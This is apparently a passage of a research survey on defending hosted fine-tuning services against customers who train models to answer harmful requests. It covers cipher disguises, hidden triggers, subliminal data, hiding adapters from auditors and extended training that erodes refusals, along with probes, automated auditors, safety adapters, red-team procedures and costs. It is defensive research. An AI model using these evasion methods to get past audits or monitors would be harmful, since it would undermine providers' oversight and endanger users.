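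Careless customers present a different problem, because their files contain nothing hostile to find. *DataShield* (2026) tries to identify the harmless examples that would weaken refusals most by measuring how far each one shifts the model's activations along a direction linked to compliance. A provider could drop the worst examples, but this may not be enough on its own. Guo and colleagues left out examples that conflicted with refusal, and this prevented only part of the damage.

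*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to compare defences against hostile files. Its seven hostile jobs each teach Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a different way to disguise harmful requests and answers. It also includes harmless jobs, such as general conversation and questions about proteins, so that a defence can't do well by blocking everything. The table gives the range of accuracy for four defences across the two kinds of job.

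| Defence | Harmless jobs | Hostile jobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |
| A separate, more capable model | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% |
| A probe on the fine-tuned model's activations | 99.6–100% | 96.8–100% |

The moderation tool was useless against disguised requests, and the probe did best. The fine-tuned model did fairly well as its own judge, but a provider shouldn't rely on it, because the customer's data can also train the model to misjudge.

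When trained only on plain text, the probe did poorly on disguises it had not seen, but adding a single family of disguises to its training data improved it greatly. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that another probe worked much better on disguised text after the model had undergone hostile fine-tuning, even though the probe was not retrained. Presumably the fine-tuning had taught the model to read the disguise.

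Every test request for the hostile jobs was both harmful and disguised, so a probe that reacted to the disguise alone would also score 100%. The near-perfect results on protein data suggest that unusual text alone does not trigger the probe, but the benchmark has no harmless disguised requests to show whether it detects harm or only disguise. The benchmark's designers also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

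The probe's designers tested it as a filter on live requests, but a provider could also use it before deployment. The provider could run the customer's training examples through the finished model, which has learned to read them, and count how many the probe flags.

### An auditor with access to both models

Egler and colleagues built an automated auditor that examines the customer's file and the finished model together, as a human investigator would, and uses each to understand the other. The auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for examining a fine-tuning job. It can read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file, and put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning. It can also write short programs and run the HEx-PHI test of harmful requests, either as written or adapted to patterns it has found in the file. When it has enough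 evidence, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

Access to the training file matters because many maliciously fine-tuned models appear safe in ordinary tests and give harmful answers only when a request follows a certain pattern. In one audit, the auditor learned a private code from three training examples and asked a harmful question in it. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

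Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune its models on the eight hostile files and five harmless ones. They audited each finished model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of hostile jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of audits of hostile jobs that the auditor flagged, with the threshold set to allow different rates of false alarms.

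| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test alone, which is closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft do after training, caught only about a fifth of hostile jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% and detected every kind of attack at least some of the time. The auditor needed the summary of the whole file to find the 1% of hostile examples hidden among HelpSteer examples. The hardest job to detect used number sequences written by a misaligned model, which showed no visible sign of the behaviour they passed on.

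The table's 1% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The detection rate also depends heavily on that one audit, because a threshold strict enough to avoid the false alarm would have caught only 6.2% of hostile jobs.

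Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were also partly justified. A model trained on a language with little available text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues showed that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues count these jobs as benign because the data was harmless and nobody intended an attack, but a provider that cares about the finished model's behaviour would still want to know about any weakening of its refusals.

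### What a reviewer could do with the flags

Hostile jobs are probably rare, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are hostile, and the auditor performs as it did with all its tools:

hostile jobs flagged = 0.562 × 10 ≈ 6

honest jobs flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

share of flags that are correct = 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

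If the provider automatically blocked every flagged job, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 6 hostile ones. If the false-alarm rate were actually 5%, it would turn away about 500 honest customers, and only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

A human reviewer can make much better use of the same flags. The reviewer examines about 106 jobs instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 19 is hostile, compared with one in 1,000 before the audit. At half an hour per job, the review would take about 53 hours. The auditor's report describes the suspicious examples and the questions that drew out harmful answers, so the reviewer can repeat those questions. The reviewer can also ask the customer what the data is for and block the job if the explanation doesn't fit. If the data is innocent but the model has lost some of its refusals, the provider can repair it. The other flagged jobs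 can go ahead after a short delay.

The provider could shorten the list of flagged jobs further with a second round of audits. Egler and colleagues tested an auditor that read ten earlier audits of the same job and then investigated further. With access only to the data and the two models, it caught 49.4% of hostile jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. An ordinary audit of this kind cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the provider could afford about ten audits of each flagged job. But the second round might repeat the mistakes of the first, and it was again tested for false alarms on only five harmless models.

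Another source of evidence for the reviewer is a reusable adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behaviour. If Δᵢ is the adapter that gives version i its behaviour, they trained one shared adapter A to

minimise −Σ log p(y | x; θ, Δᵢ, A)

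where x is a general question about the model's habits and y is a correct description of the behaviour. Only A changes during this training. A second stage then rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. Afterwards the provider can attach A to a customer's model that it has never seen and ask the same questions.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models that had been separately trained to answer disguised harmful requests. It identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once in seven of the nine models. An attempt counted as a success if any of five guesses was right, but a provider wouldn't know which guess was right and would have to investigate all five. All nine models were hostile, so the test couldn't measure how often the adapter raises false alarms. Merrill and Medley (2026), in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, showed that an attacker can hide a hostile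 adapter from this method, reducing detection from 100% to between 0% and 20%. The method is therefore more useful for suggesting what a reviewer should investigate than for deciding that a fine-tuning job is safe.

Other researchers examine the weights of the customer's adapter without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfectly separating poisoned from harmless adapters in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but leaves testing against attackers who adapt to the method for later work. This kind of check would be easy to add to an audit because it needs neither test prompts nor the customer's data.

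### Combining checks with safety adapters

A safety adapter can limit the harm from hostile jobs that pass the check. In the example with 10,000 jobs, the auditor misses about four hostile ones, and the provider serves the resulting models. If the provider adds a safety adapter to every customer's model, these four are protected too. Buffer-and-Reinforce, for instance, kept the harmful score low even when the whole training file was harmful. But that test used openly harmful data and plainly worded requests. Egler and colleagues' hostile jobs mostly looked harmless, and the resulting models often responded harmfully only to requests in a certain form, so an adapter might do much less against them.

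If a fine-tuned model fails its safety test, the provider can also repair it with a safety adapter and test it again instead of blocking it. This would spare many careless customers from guessing what was wrong with their data. The second test has to use the exact version that the provider will serve, with every adapter merged or attached as it will be in use.

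## Testing the safeguard against a determined customer

Checking a finished model tells a provider how that model behaves, but not whether a customer who studies the safeguard could defeat it. To find that out, the provider has to play the hostile customer itself before it relies on a safety adapter. A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Decide what the customer can do. In a typical service, the customer can upload any file that passes the data screen, adjust the learning rate and the number of passes within set limits, submit a certain number of jobs, and sometimes fine-tune a finished model again.
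2. Attack with several classes of data: openly harmful examples, mixtures of harmful and harmless ones, examples that urge obedience, disguised requests and hidden triggers.
3. For each class, search over the settings that the customer controls, instead of using the ones that the adapter's designers chose.
4. Set aside any attacked model that has lost more than a fixed share of its general ability, because it is of little use to an attacker.
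5. Run the same attacks on the base model without the adapter, for comparison.
6. Report the worst result as well as the mean, along with task accuracy and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

Hossain and colleagues did much of this for open-weight models in TamperBench, where the limit on lost ability was 10%.

### What the customer can do

Most tests of hosted fine-tuning allow the customer to do less than this. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes another defence, describes the usual assumption that a certain share of the examples in the customer's file are harmful and the rest are harmless. But a hostile customer chooses that share, and a safeguard can look good at one value and fail at another.

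Researchers had proposed freezing the layers of a model that seem to matter most for safety, and had tested this on ordinary data and data with hidden triggers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and let an attacker train the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and five other models did no better. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, the model with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused 8% to 14%. Freezing layers could therefore help a customer whose file is slightly contaminated, but a provider that stopped testing at 5% would badly overestimate how well it works.

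The harmful test data should also come from a different dataset than the one used to build the safeguard. When Ham and colleagues tested Booster this way on Llama-3-8B, the harmful score was 58.1%, and the model solved only 40.0% of the mathematics problems. They think Booster had adapted too closely to the provider's harmful examples.

Longer training is the simplest way for an attacker to try harder. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six hardening methods to four models, then trained each hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

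These attacks were each run once, on open weights, and a host can stop the training earlier. But if a service allows three passes over the data per job and lets a customer fine-tune the same model ten times, the test should cover at least thirty passes. The provider can leave out attacks that its service makes impossible. For instance, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests its defence against changes to the training settings and the loss function, but a customer who only uploads data can't change the loss function.

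Zloczower and colleagues' results also show why a provider needs the ability limit and an unprotected model for comparison. When Zephyr was protected with a method called VAA, its harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but its average score on four ability tests was only 0.425 even before the attack, compared with 0.664 for unprotected Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B, the attack made the VAA model more harmful but left the attacker with a poor model, because its ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

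There is no standard limit on how much ability a fine-tuned model may lose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) flags a fine-tuned model if its score falls more than five percentage points below the base model's, and excludes ability tests from some comparisons if they cover the same subject as the training data. A provider should also exclude such tests, since training on mathematics can raise a mathematics score while other abilities decline.

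### What the published adapters have faced

Neither Buffer-and-Reinforce nor SafeGene has been through a test like this. The table shows what their designers tried.

| Test | Buffer-and-Reinforce | SafeGene |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data for a narrow task | Yes, three tasks (two with 10% harmful data mixed in) | Yes, four tasks |
| Harmless general instructions | No | No |
| Openly harmful data | Yes, 10% to 100% of the file | No |
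| Examples urging obedience, or disguised requests | No | No |
| Hidden trigger | Yes | No |
| Longest training | Ten passes | Five passes |
| Search over the customer's settings | No | No |
| Fine-tuning the finished model again | No | No |
| Customer who knows the defence | No | No |
| Manipulative prompts | Three techniques | No |
| Conversations of several turns | No | No |
| Refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous | No | No |

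Buffer-and-Reinforce did well against the hidden trigger, with a harmful score of 8.8%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its score of 3.1% against GCG, a technique that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, is weaker evidence of protection, because GCG seems not to have made even the undefended model more harmful. That model answered about 75% of plain requests harmfully, and GCG succeeded 74.7% of the time.

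Ham and colleagues varied the number of training passes and the size of the fine-tuning file, but used only one learning rate for each combination of model and task. This is a concern because Security Vectors, a similar method, weakened at a high learning rate.

The most important untested case is a customer who knows how the safeguard works. The buffer works only if the model already fits the customer's harmful examples, and Ham and colleagues' harmful data, like the buffer's, consisted of plain questions with plain answers. Nobody has shown what happens when the model doesn't already fit the harmful data, and disguised requests would be an obvious first test. SafeGene is untested even on ordinary harmful data. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack designed against either method, probably more because the methods are new than because they are strong.

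Repeated fine-tuning is another open question. If the provider merges the safety adapter into the finished model and the customer then trains that model further, the second job could weaken the protection. The provider could avoid this by storing the customer adapter separately, resuming training from that adapter, and adding the safety adapter again after each job, but it would still have to test the result.

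Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested a safety adapter against a wider range of prompts. They first trained adapters on refused harmful requests and successful manipulative prompts, but these worked poorly against manipulations that were not in the training data. This should worry providers, since the safety adapters in Buffer-and-Reinforce and SafeGene are also trained on refusals of known harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja then trained an adapter on about 18,000 invented conversations and stories in which an AI follows a written set of principles, and subtracted a second adapter trained on similar text without ethical content. The resulting adapter raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of resisting attacks by about 30 percentage points in conversations where the attacker worked towards a harmful request over several turns. Their study is a good example of how to test prompts,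 but it did not test what happens when a customer fine-tunes the model.

### When the judge mistakes nonsense for harm

A well-designed attack can still give a misleading result if the judge model scores the answers wrongly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) found that judges often do this after narrow fine-tuning.

They object that researchers tend to choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real customer keeps whichever version does the job best. They therefore based each comparison on a task whose answers a program can check. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless data sets. Four of these covered school mathematics, science questions with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The fifth, Alpaca, has no answers that a program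 can check, and they used it for a separate comparison of judges. For each model and data set, they tried two adapter ranks and two choices of layers, for a total of 80 training runs of five passes each. After every pass, they measured task accuracy, the coherence of the answers, and safety on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources.

Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, so a study that stops after one pass may measure the harmfulness of a version that few customers would choose.

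The models trained on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions often answered harmful prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3, the judge model, labelled many of these answers unsafe. When one prompt asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, the model replied "FALSE", and the judge labelled it unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, judged harmfulness rose as the answers became less coherent.

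This can make a repair look better than it is. After ordinary training on the multiple-choice questions, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B had a harmful score of 48.7%. With Safe LoRA, the most accurate version had a harmful score of 5.8% and was only one point less accurate. But Safe LoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of the 43-point improvement probably comes from the judge making fewer mistakes.

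The same could be true of SafeGene. Its customer tasks also called for very short answers, and Wang and colleagues did not report how coherent the model's answers to harmful prompts were. Some of the harm they measured after fine-tuning, and some of the repair, may reflect a change in how often the model gave one-word answers.

Comparisons between methods also depend on which version of the model the researchers pick. The table gives task accuracy, then the harmful score.

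| Model and task | Ordinary adapter, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

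On Llama and mathematics, choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one lowers the harmful score by 0.7 points and accuracy by 18 points. On Qwen3-8B and science, Safe LoRA is worse on both measures whichever version one picks. A ranking of methods based on one model and task could easily reverse on another.

Measured safety also depends on the choice of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics was safer than the base model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only small models, one repair method and English prompts, so they can't say which published rankings are wrong. But a provider has good reason to distrust small differences in measured safety.

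To reduce these errors, a provider can count an answer as harmful only if it is also coherent, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does. It then also has to report the share of coherent answers, because a model that writes mostly nonsense would score low on harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the customer's task. For example, if a model answers only with letters, the provider can test whether it picks the harmful option from a list.

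The provider should count refusals and harmful answers separately. Lee and colleagues compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard's labels on 91,090 answers, and the two disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no standard refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. The provider should also check its judge model against human labels based on its own policy, since *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most judge models become much less accurate when given a different definition of safety.

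### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a provider tries 300 independent harmful prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is about 1%. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is 0.99%. A service that receives 10,000 similar requests a month could therefore still answer about 100 of them harmfully. For other test sizes with no harmful answers, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

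The bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, they may provide little more evidence than 30 prompts, for which the bound is 9.5%. The 9.5% bound also applies to each 30-prompt category in HEx-PHI. These bounds also assume that future requests will resemble the test prompts, but a hostile customer will look for requests that don't.

A provider should also sample several answers to each prompt, at the temperature its customers will use, because a model that refuses a prompt once may comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant answer, the median number of attempts needed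 to get one was two.

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. In Ham and colleagues' test with half of the customer's file harmful, the average harmful score of Panacea, which repairs the model after fine-tuning, was 52.5 ± 22.3% over three random seeds. If 22.3 is the standard deviation, a single run could easily give 30%, which looks much better than Lisa's average of 64%, or 75%, which is close to the 81% with no defence. Even the average of the three runs is nearly uninformative. Its 95% confidence interval is

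52.5 ± 4.30 × 22.3 / √3 = 52.5 ± 55.4

which covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. (The factor 4.30 is large because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.) It would take about 22 runs to narrow the interval to ±10 points. For Buffer-and-Reinforce in the same test, the result was 8.2 ± 0.3%, and the same formula gives an interval of about 7.5% to 8.9%.

Ham and colleagues compared files of different sizes. Panacea's harmful score was 41.0% with 1,000 examples, 88.3% with 2,000 and 62.9% with 2,500. Scores vary so much between runs that these differences may be noise, so we can't tell from them whether file size has any effect.

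A small spread does not rule out an occasional bad run, and a customer who can submit several jobs needs only one bad run. If a tenth of runs fail, a customer with ten independent jobs has a 65% chance of at least one failure. After three clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for the prompts. Bringing that bound below 10% takes 29 clean runs. The provider can save effort by trying each setting once and then repeating only the most harmful ones.

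The provider should retest the worst settings with new seeds and new prompts, because the worst result of a search is partly bad luck. If 40 settings all had a true harmful score of 8%, testing each with 300 prompts would typically give the worst one a measured score of about 11%.

### Harmless requests and ordinary work

A safety adapter could withstand every attack by refusing too much. The usual check for this is to ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest has 250 of these and 200 similar questions that are unsafe, and OR-Bench-Hard is a harder test of the same kind. The provider should ask each test customer's model these questions with and without the adapter, since fine-tuning can also change how often the model refuses.

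Lowet and Kurzeja found that this side effect can be substantial. At the strength that worked well against attacks, their adapters raised refusals on the two tests by 10 to 18 percentage points. With 250 questions, a provider can detect a rise of that size, but not one of a point or two. Lowering the adapters' strength reduced both refusals and protection. A provider that changes the strength after testing would have to repeat both halves of the test.

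For Buffer-and-Reinforce and SafeGene, the rate of excessive refusal is simply unknown. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGene needs this check.

Testing accuracy on the customer's held-out examples is necessary but may miss other damage. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters had little effect on scores in general knowledge or mathematics, but lowered them in coding and in calling software tools. None of Ham and colleagues' accuracy tests involved coding, so a customer who wants a coding assistant can't tell from their results whether the safeguard would make it worse. The provider should include at least one test customer for each main kind of work it sells, and compare each protected model with an ordinary fine-tuned model trained on the same file.

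## What each safeguard costs and how to choose

A safeguard can add work for the provider at four points. The provider may have to prepare something once, such as a safety adapter or a hardened base model. It may also have to do extra work on each customer's training job and each time the finished model answers a request. When it replaces the base model, it has to repeat most of the preparation.

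For one base model, the computing time for N training jobs is

F + N(c + e)

F is the one-off preparation, c is the ordinary training time for one job, and e is the time the safeguard adds to it. The formula leaves out the work on each request and the work of replacing the base model, either of which can exceed everything the formula includes.

### Computing time for training

Ham and colleagues timed nine safeguards on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Ordinary training of a customer adapter took 3.93 minutes. A job took 4.21 minutes in total with SafeInstruct, 11.42 with Lisa and 202.92 with AsFT. The table shows the time each safeguard adds and a total for 100 jobs, calculated with the formula.

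| Method | Preparation, once (min) | Extra per job (min) | Total for 100 jobs (hours) | Peak memory during customer's training (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 39.1 |
| SafeInstruct | 0 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 39.5 |
| Security Vectors | 38.29 | 0 | 7.2 | 39.1 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 30.04 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 39.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 0 | 0.89 | 8.0 | 39.1 |
| Antidote | 0 | 2.11 | 10.1 | 39.1 |
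| LDIFS | 0 | 3.31 | 12.1 | 55.5 |
| Lisa | 0 | 7.49 | 19.0 | 40.9 |
| Panacea | 0 | 14.26 | 30.3 | 75.0 |
| AsFT | 1.71 | 198.99 | 338.2 | 119.1 |

A method with preparation F₁ and extra time e₁ becomes cheaper than one with F₂ and e₂ once

N > (F₁ − F₂) / (e₂ − e₁)

Buffer-and-Reinforce breaks even with Lisa at 30.04 / (7.49 − 0.25) = 4.1 jobs, so it takes less total time from the 5th job. It breaks even with Safe LoRA at 30.04 / (0.89 − 0.25) = 46.9 jobs, so it takes less total time from the 47th. Against SafeInstruct, the break-even point is 30.04 / (0.28 − 0.25), or about 1,000 jobs. This last figure is unreliable because the per-job times differ by only 0.03 minutes, which is less than two seconds, and a timing error of that size could halve the break-even point or remove it.

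The dollar costs are small. If an A100 costs $2 an hour, Buffer-and-Reinforce would add about $85 to the bill for 10,000 jobs, SafeInstruct about $95, Lisa about $2,500 and AsFT about $66,000. Egler and colleagues paid about $1 per automated audit, so auditing every job would add about $10,000. A provider choosing between SafeInstruct and Buffer-and-Reinforce can therefore ignore the difference in computing time and should decide on safety and side effects.

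These timings come from one model with 8 billion parameters and customer files of 1,000 examples. A larger model should lengthen every timing by roughly the same factor, leaving the break-even points about where they are. A longer file would move the break-even point between Buffer-and-Reinforce and SafeInstruct, because SafeInstruct adds refusals in proportion to the file, while merging two adapters takes the same quarter of a minute however long the customer trained. With 10,000 examples, SafeInstruct might add 2.8 minutes per job, and Buffer-and-Reinforce would then take less total time from the 12th job. The comparison with Safe LoRA would not change.

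*Q-realign* (2026), which proposes repairing a model while compressing its weights for serving, makes the same distinction. Its repair took 1.4 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 9-billion-parameter one, regardless of the number of training steps. Lisa added 2.2 and 3.1 hours in the same comparison, but Ham and colleagues measured seven and a half minutes for Lisa on a model of similar size. A provider should therefore time a method on its own jobs before planning around it.

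Memory can matter more than time, because it determines which GPUs a provider can use. A100s come with 40 or 80 GB. Ordinary training just fits on the smaller card, but Lisa needs slightly more than 40 GB. LDIFS needs another 16 GB, about the size of a second copy of the model, presumably because it compares the model in training with the original. AsFT needs 119 GB, which is more than the larger card has.

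The training time and memory figures for Buffer-and-Reinforce are identical to those for ordinary training, although an attached adapter normally adds a little to both. This could be because the buffer is merged into a temporary copy of the base model before the run. The preparation took 41.1 GB of memory, so it needs the larger GPU.

The preparation figure also excludes the work of collecting 5,000 harmful requests with both kinds of answer and finding good settings. Several methods with no preparation time still need tuning for each base model, and each setting a provider tries requires at least one training run and one safety test.

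### The cost of hardening

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR on eight 80 GB A100s. They do not report how long it took, but their settings allow a rough estimate. The version that protects refusals ran 100 rounds, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps on 64 examples per step. That is about 410,000 examples, compared with 3,000 for a customer who makes three passes over 1,000 examples. If each example took as long as in Ham and colleagues' ordinary training, the refusal version would need about 9 A100-hours. The version that removes dangerous knowledge ran 750 rounds and would need about 67 A100-hours. The true figures are probably higher, since TAR updates all the weights and also computes its own losses.

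Tamirisa and colleagues greatly reduced the computing needed for tamper-resistant training by treating the intermediate points of one 64-step attack as a series of shorter attacks, instead of running each length separately. They also found that longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting resistance, so a provider can get some extra protection by using more computing.

Other hardening methods add less overhead to training. *Vaccine* (2024) reports that its method doubled the time per training step on a 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.12 to 0.24 seconds, and needed almost no extra memory. RepNoise took 0.29 seconds per step and raised memory use from 49 to 76 GB.

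Even 67 GPU-hours is little compute for a company that trains language models, and it only has to do this training once for all its customers. TAR's bigger drawback is that the model loses some ability, which affects every customer. Customers can still teach a TAR model new subjects. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity version's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on biosecurity questions rose by only two points. But training on the removed subject tends to make the model worse at everything else too. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that an honest customer whose data contains such material could end up with a poor model. This might make the service unsuitable for a biology company.

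### Merged weights or separate adapters

Merging adapters into the base model adds no work to each request, but the provider then needs a separate full copy of the model for each customer. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, so five copies nearly fill an 80 GB GPU.

Merging also wastes computing time when many customers share a GPU. GPUs are most efficient when they multiply many requests by the same matrix in one batch, but merging gives each customer a different matrix. If the provider keeps the adapters separate, all customers' requests can go through W_base together, and only the small term B(Ax) differs between them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the GPU cannot include different customers' adapters in that batched multiplication, so the server needs special code for them.

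Sheng, Cao and colleagues built such a server, which they describe in *S-LoRA* (2023). The server holds all the adapters in main memory, moves the ones it needs onto the GPU, and predicts which ones the next batch will need so it can load them in time. The table gives requests per second on one 80 GB A100, using Llama-7B and rank-8 adapters.

| Customers' adapters | Separate adapters | Merged copies |
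|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory |

Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 reduced throughput by only about 5%. With two adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model, the advantage over merged copies was much smaller: separate adapters handled 4.49 requests per second and merged copies 3.83. Sheng and colleagues also tried keeping one copy of the model and swapping merged adapters in and out. This was faster than separate adapters with one adapter, but slower with more than two, because the GPU was underused during the swaps. So merging suits a large customer with its own GPUs, and separate adapters suit a service with many small customers. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration of separate adapters, which served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single A100.

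A safety adapter fits either arrangement. Two adapters added together are the same as one adapter with a higher rank:

B_cust A_cust + B_safe A_safe = [B_cust B_safe] [A_cust ; A_safe]

The brackets on the right mean that the provider puts the two B matrices side by side and stacks the two A matrices. A rank-32 customer adapter and a rank-32 safety adapter then form one rank-64 adapter, which a server like S-LoRA can handle like any other. This also works for Buffer-and-Reinforce, because its projection and averaging change only the entries of these matrices. However, higher ranks reduce throughput. With 2,000 adapters of mixed ranks from 8 to 64, S-LoRA handled 6.71 requests per second, 12% fewer than when all adapters had rank 8.

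The choice matters most when the provider wants to improve the safety adapter later, perhaps after someone finds a way around it. If the provider stores the shared safety adapter as a separate file, as it could with TRACE, it can update every customer's model by replacing that one file. With Buffer-and-Reinforce, it has to redo the projection for each customer, which would take about four hours on one A100 for 1,000 customers. With merged weights, it has to rebuild and reload every customer's full model. It can only do this cleanly if it has kept the customer adapters, so a provider should keep them however it serves the models. All three kinds of update change the models customers are using, so the provider should test the new models before switching over.

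Safeguards that run beside the model can use much more compute than any adapter. Suppose a customer's model uses 100 GPU-hours a month to answer requests. A side network like the one Krishna and colleagues tested, which added about 5% to the running time, would use 5 GPU-hours every month. That is 1,200 times the 15 seconds it takes to merge a safety adapter once. A separate filter as large as the model would use about 100 GPU-hours a month. Running the large filter only on requests that a low-compute probe has flagged avoids most of that computation.

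### When the base model changes

When a provider introduces a new base model, it has to train a new buffer and safety adapter, or harden the new model, and then find suitable settings again. For Buffer-and-Reinforce, training would take another half hour on a model of the same size. Testing takes longer, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten training runs fail requires 29 runs without a failure. Those runs would take about two hours, plus the time to generate and judge the answers.

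HyperSafe needs more upkeep than this, because the provider has to train many side networks on each new base model before it can train the hypernetwork. A text filter needs the least, because its only input is text and the provider can keep using it when the base model changes.

Customers also share the upkeep, because they have to fine-tune again on the new model. The provider then has to run its safeguards on every job a second time, which adds another N(c + e) to the total cost.

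### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, which most of the early research attacked. According to its published timeline, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit new jobs until 6 January 2027.

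Finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last day before the deadline can use the result for little more than a week. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted, and another expected six months' notice before a shutdown, but OpenAI gave three. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

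In an email quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI told developers that fewer uses now require fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better and prompting has become cheaper and faster. The published timeline for the shutdown gives no reason. Some forum users suspected a shortage of GPUs. Safety may have played a part, since screening and testing every job costs money and annoys customers, but OpenAI does not appear to have given it as a reason, and nothing the company has published supports this explanation.

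Other companies still host fine-tuning. Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own data screen and model test, is separate from the platform OpenAI is closing. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI cloud service and Amazon offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock.

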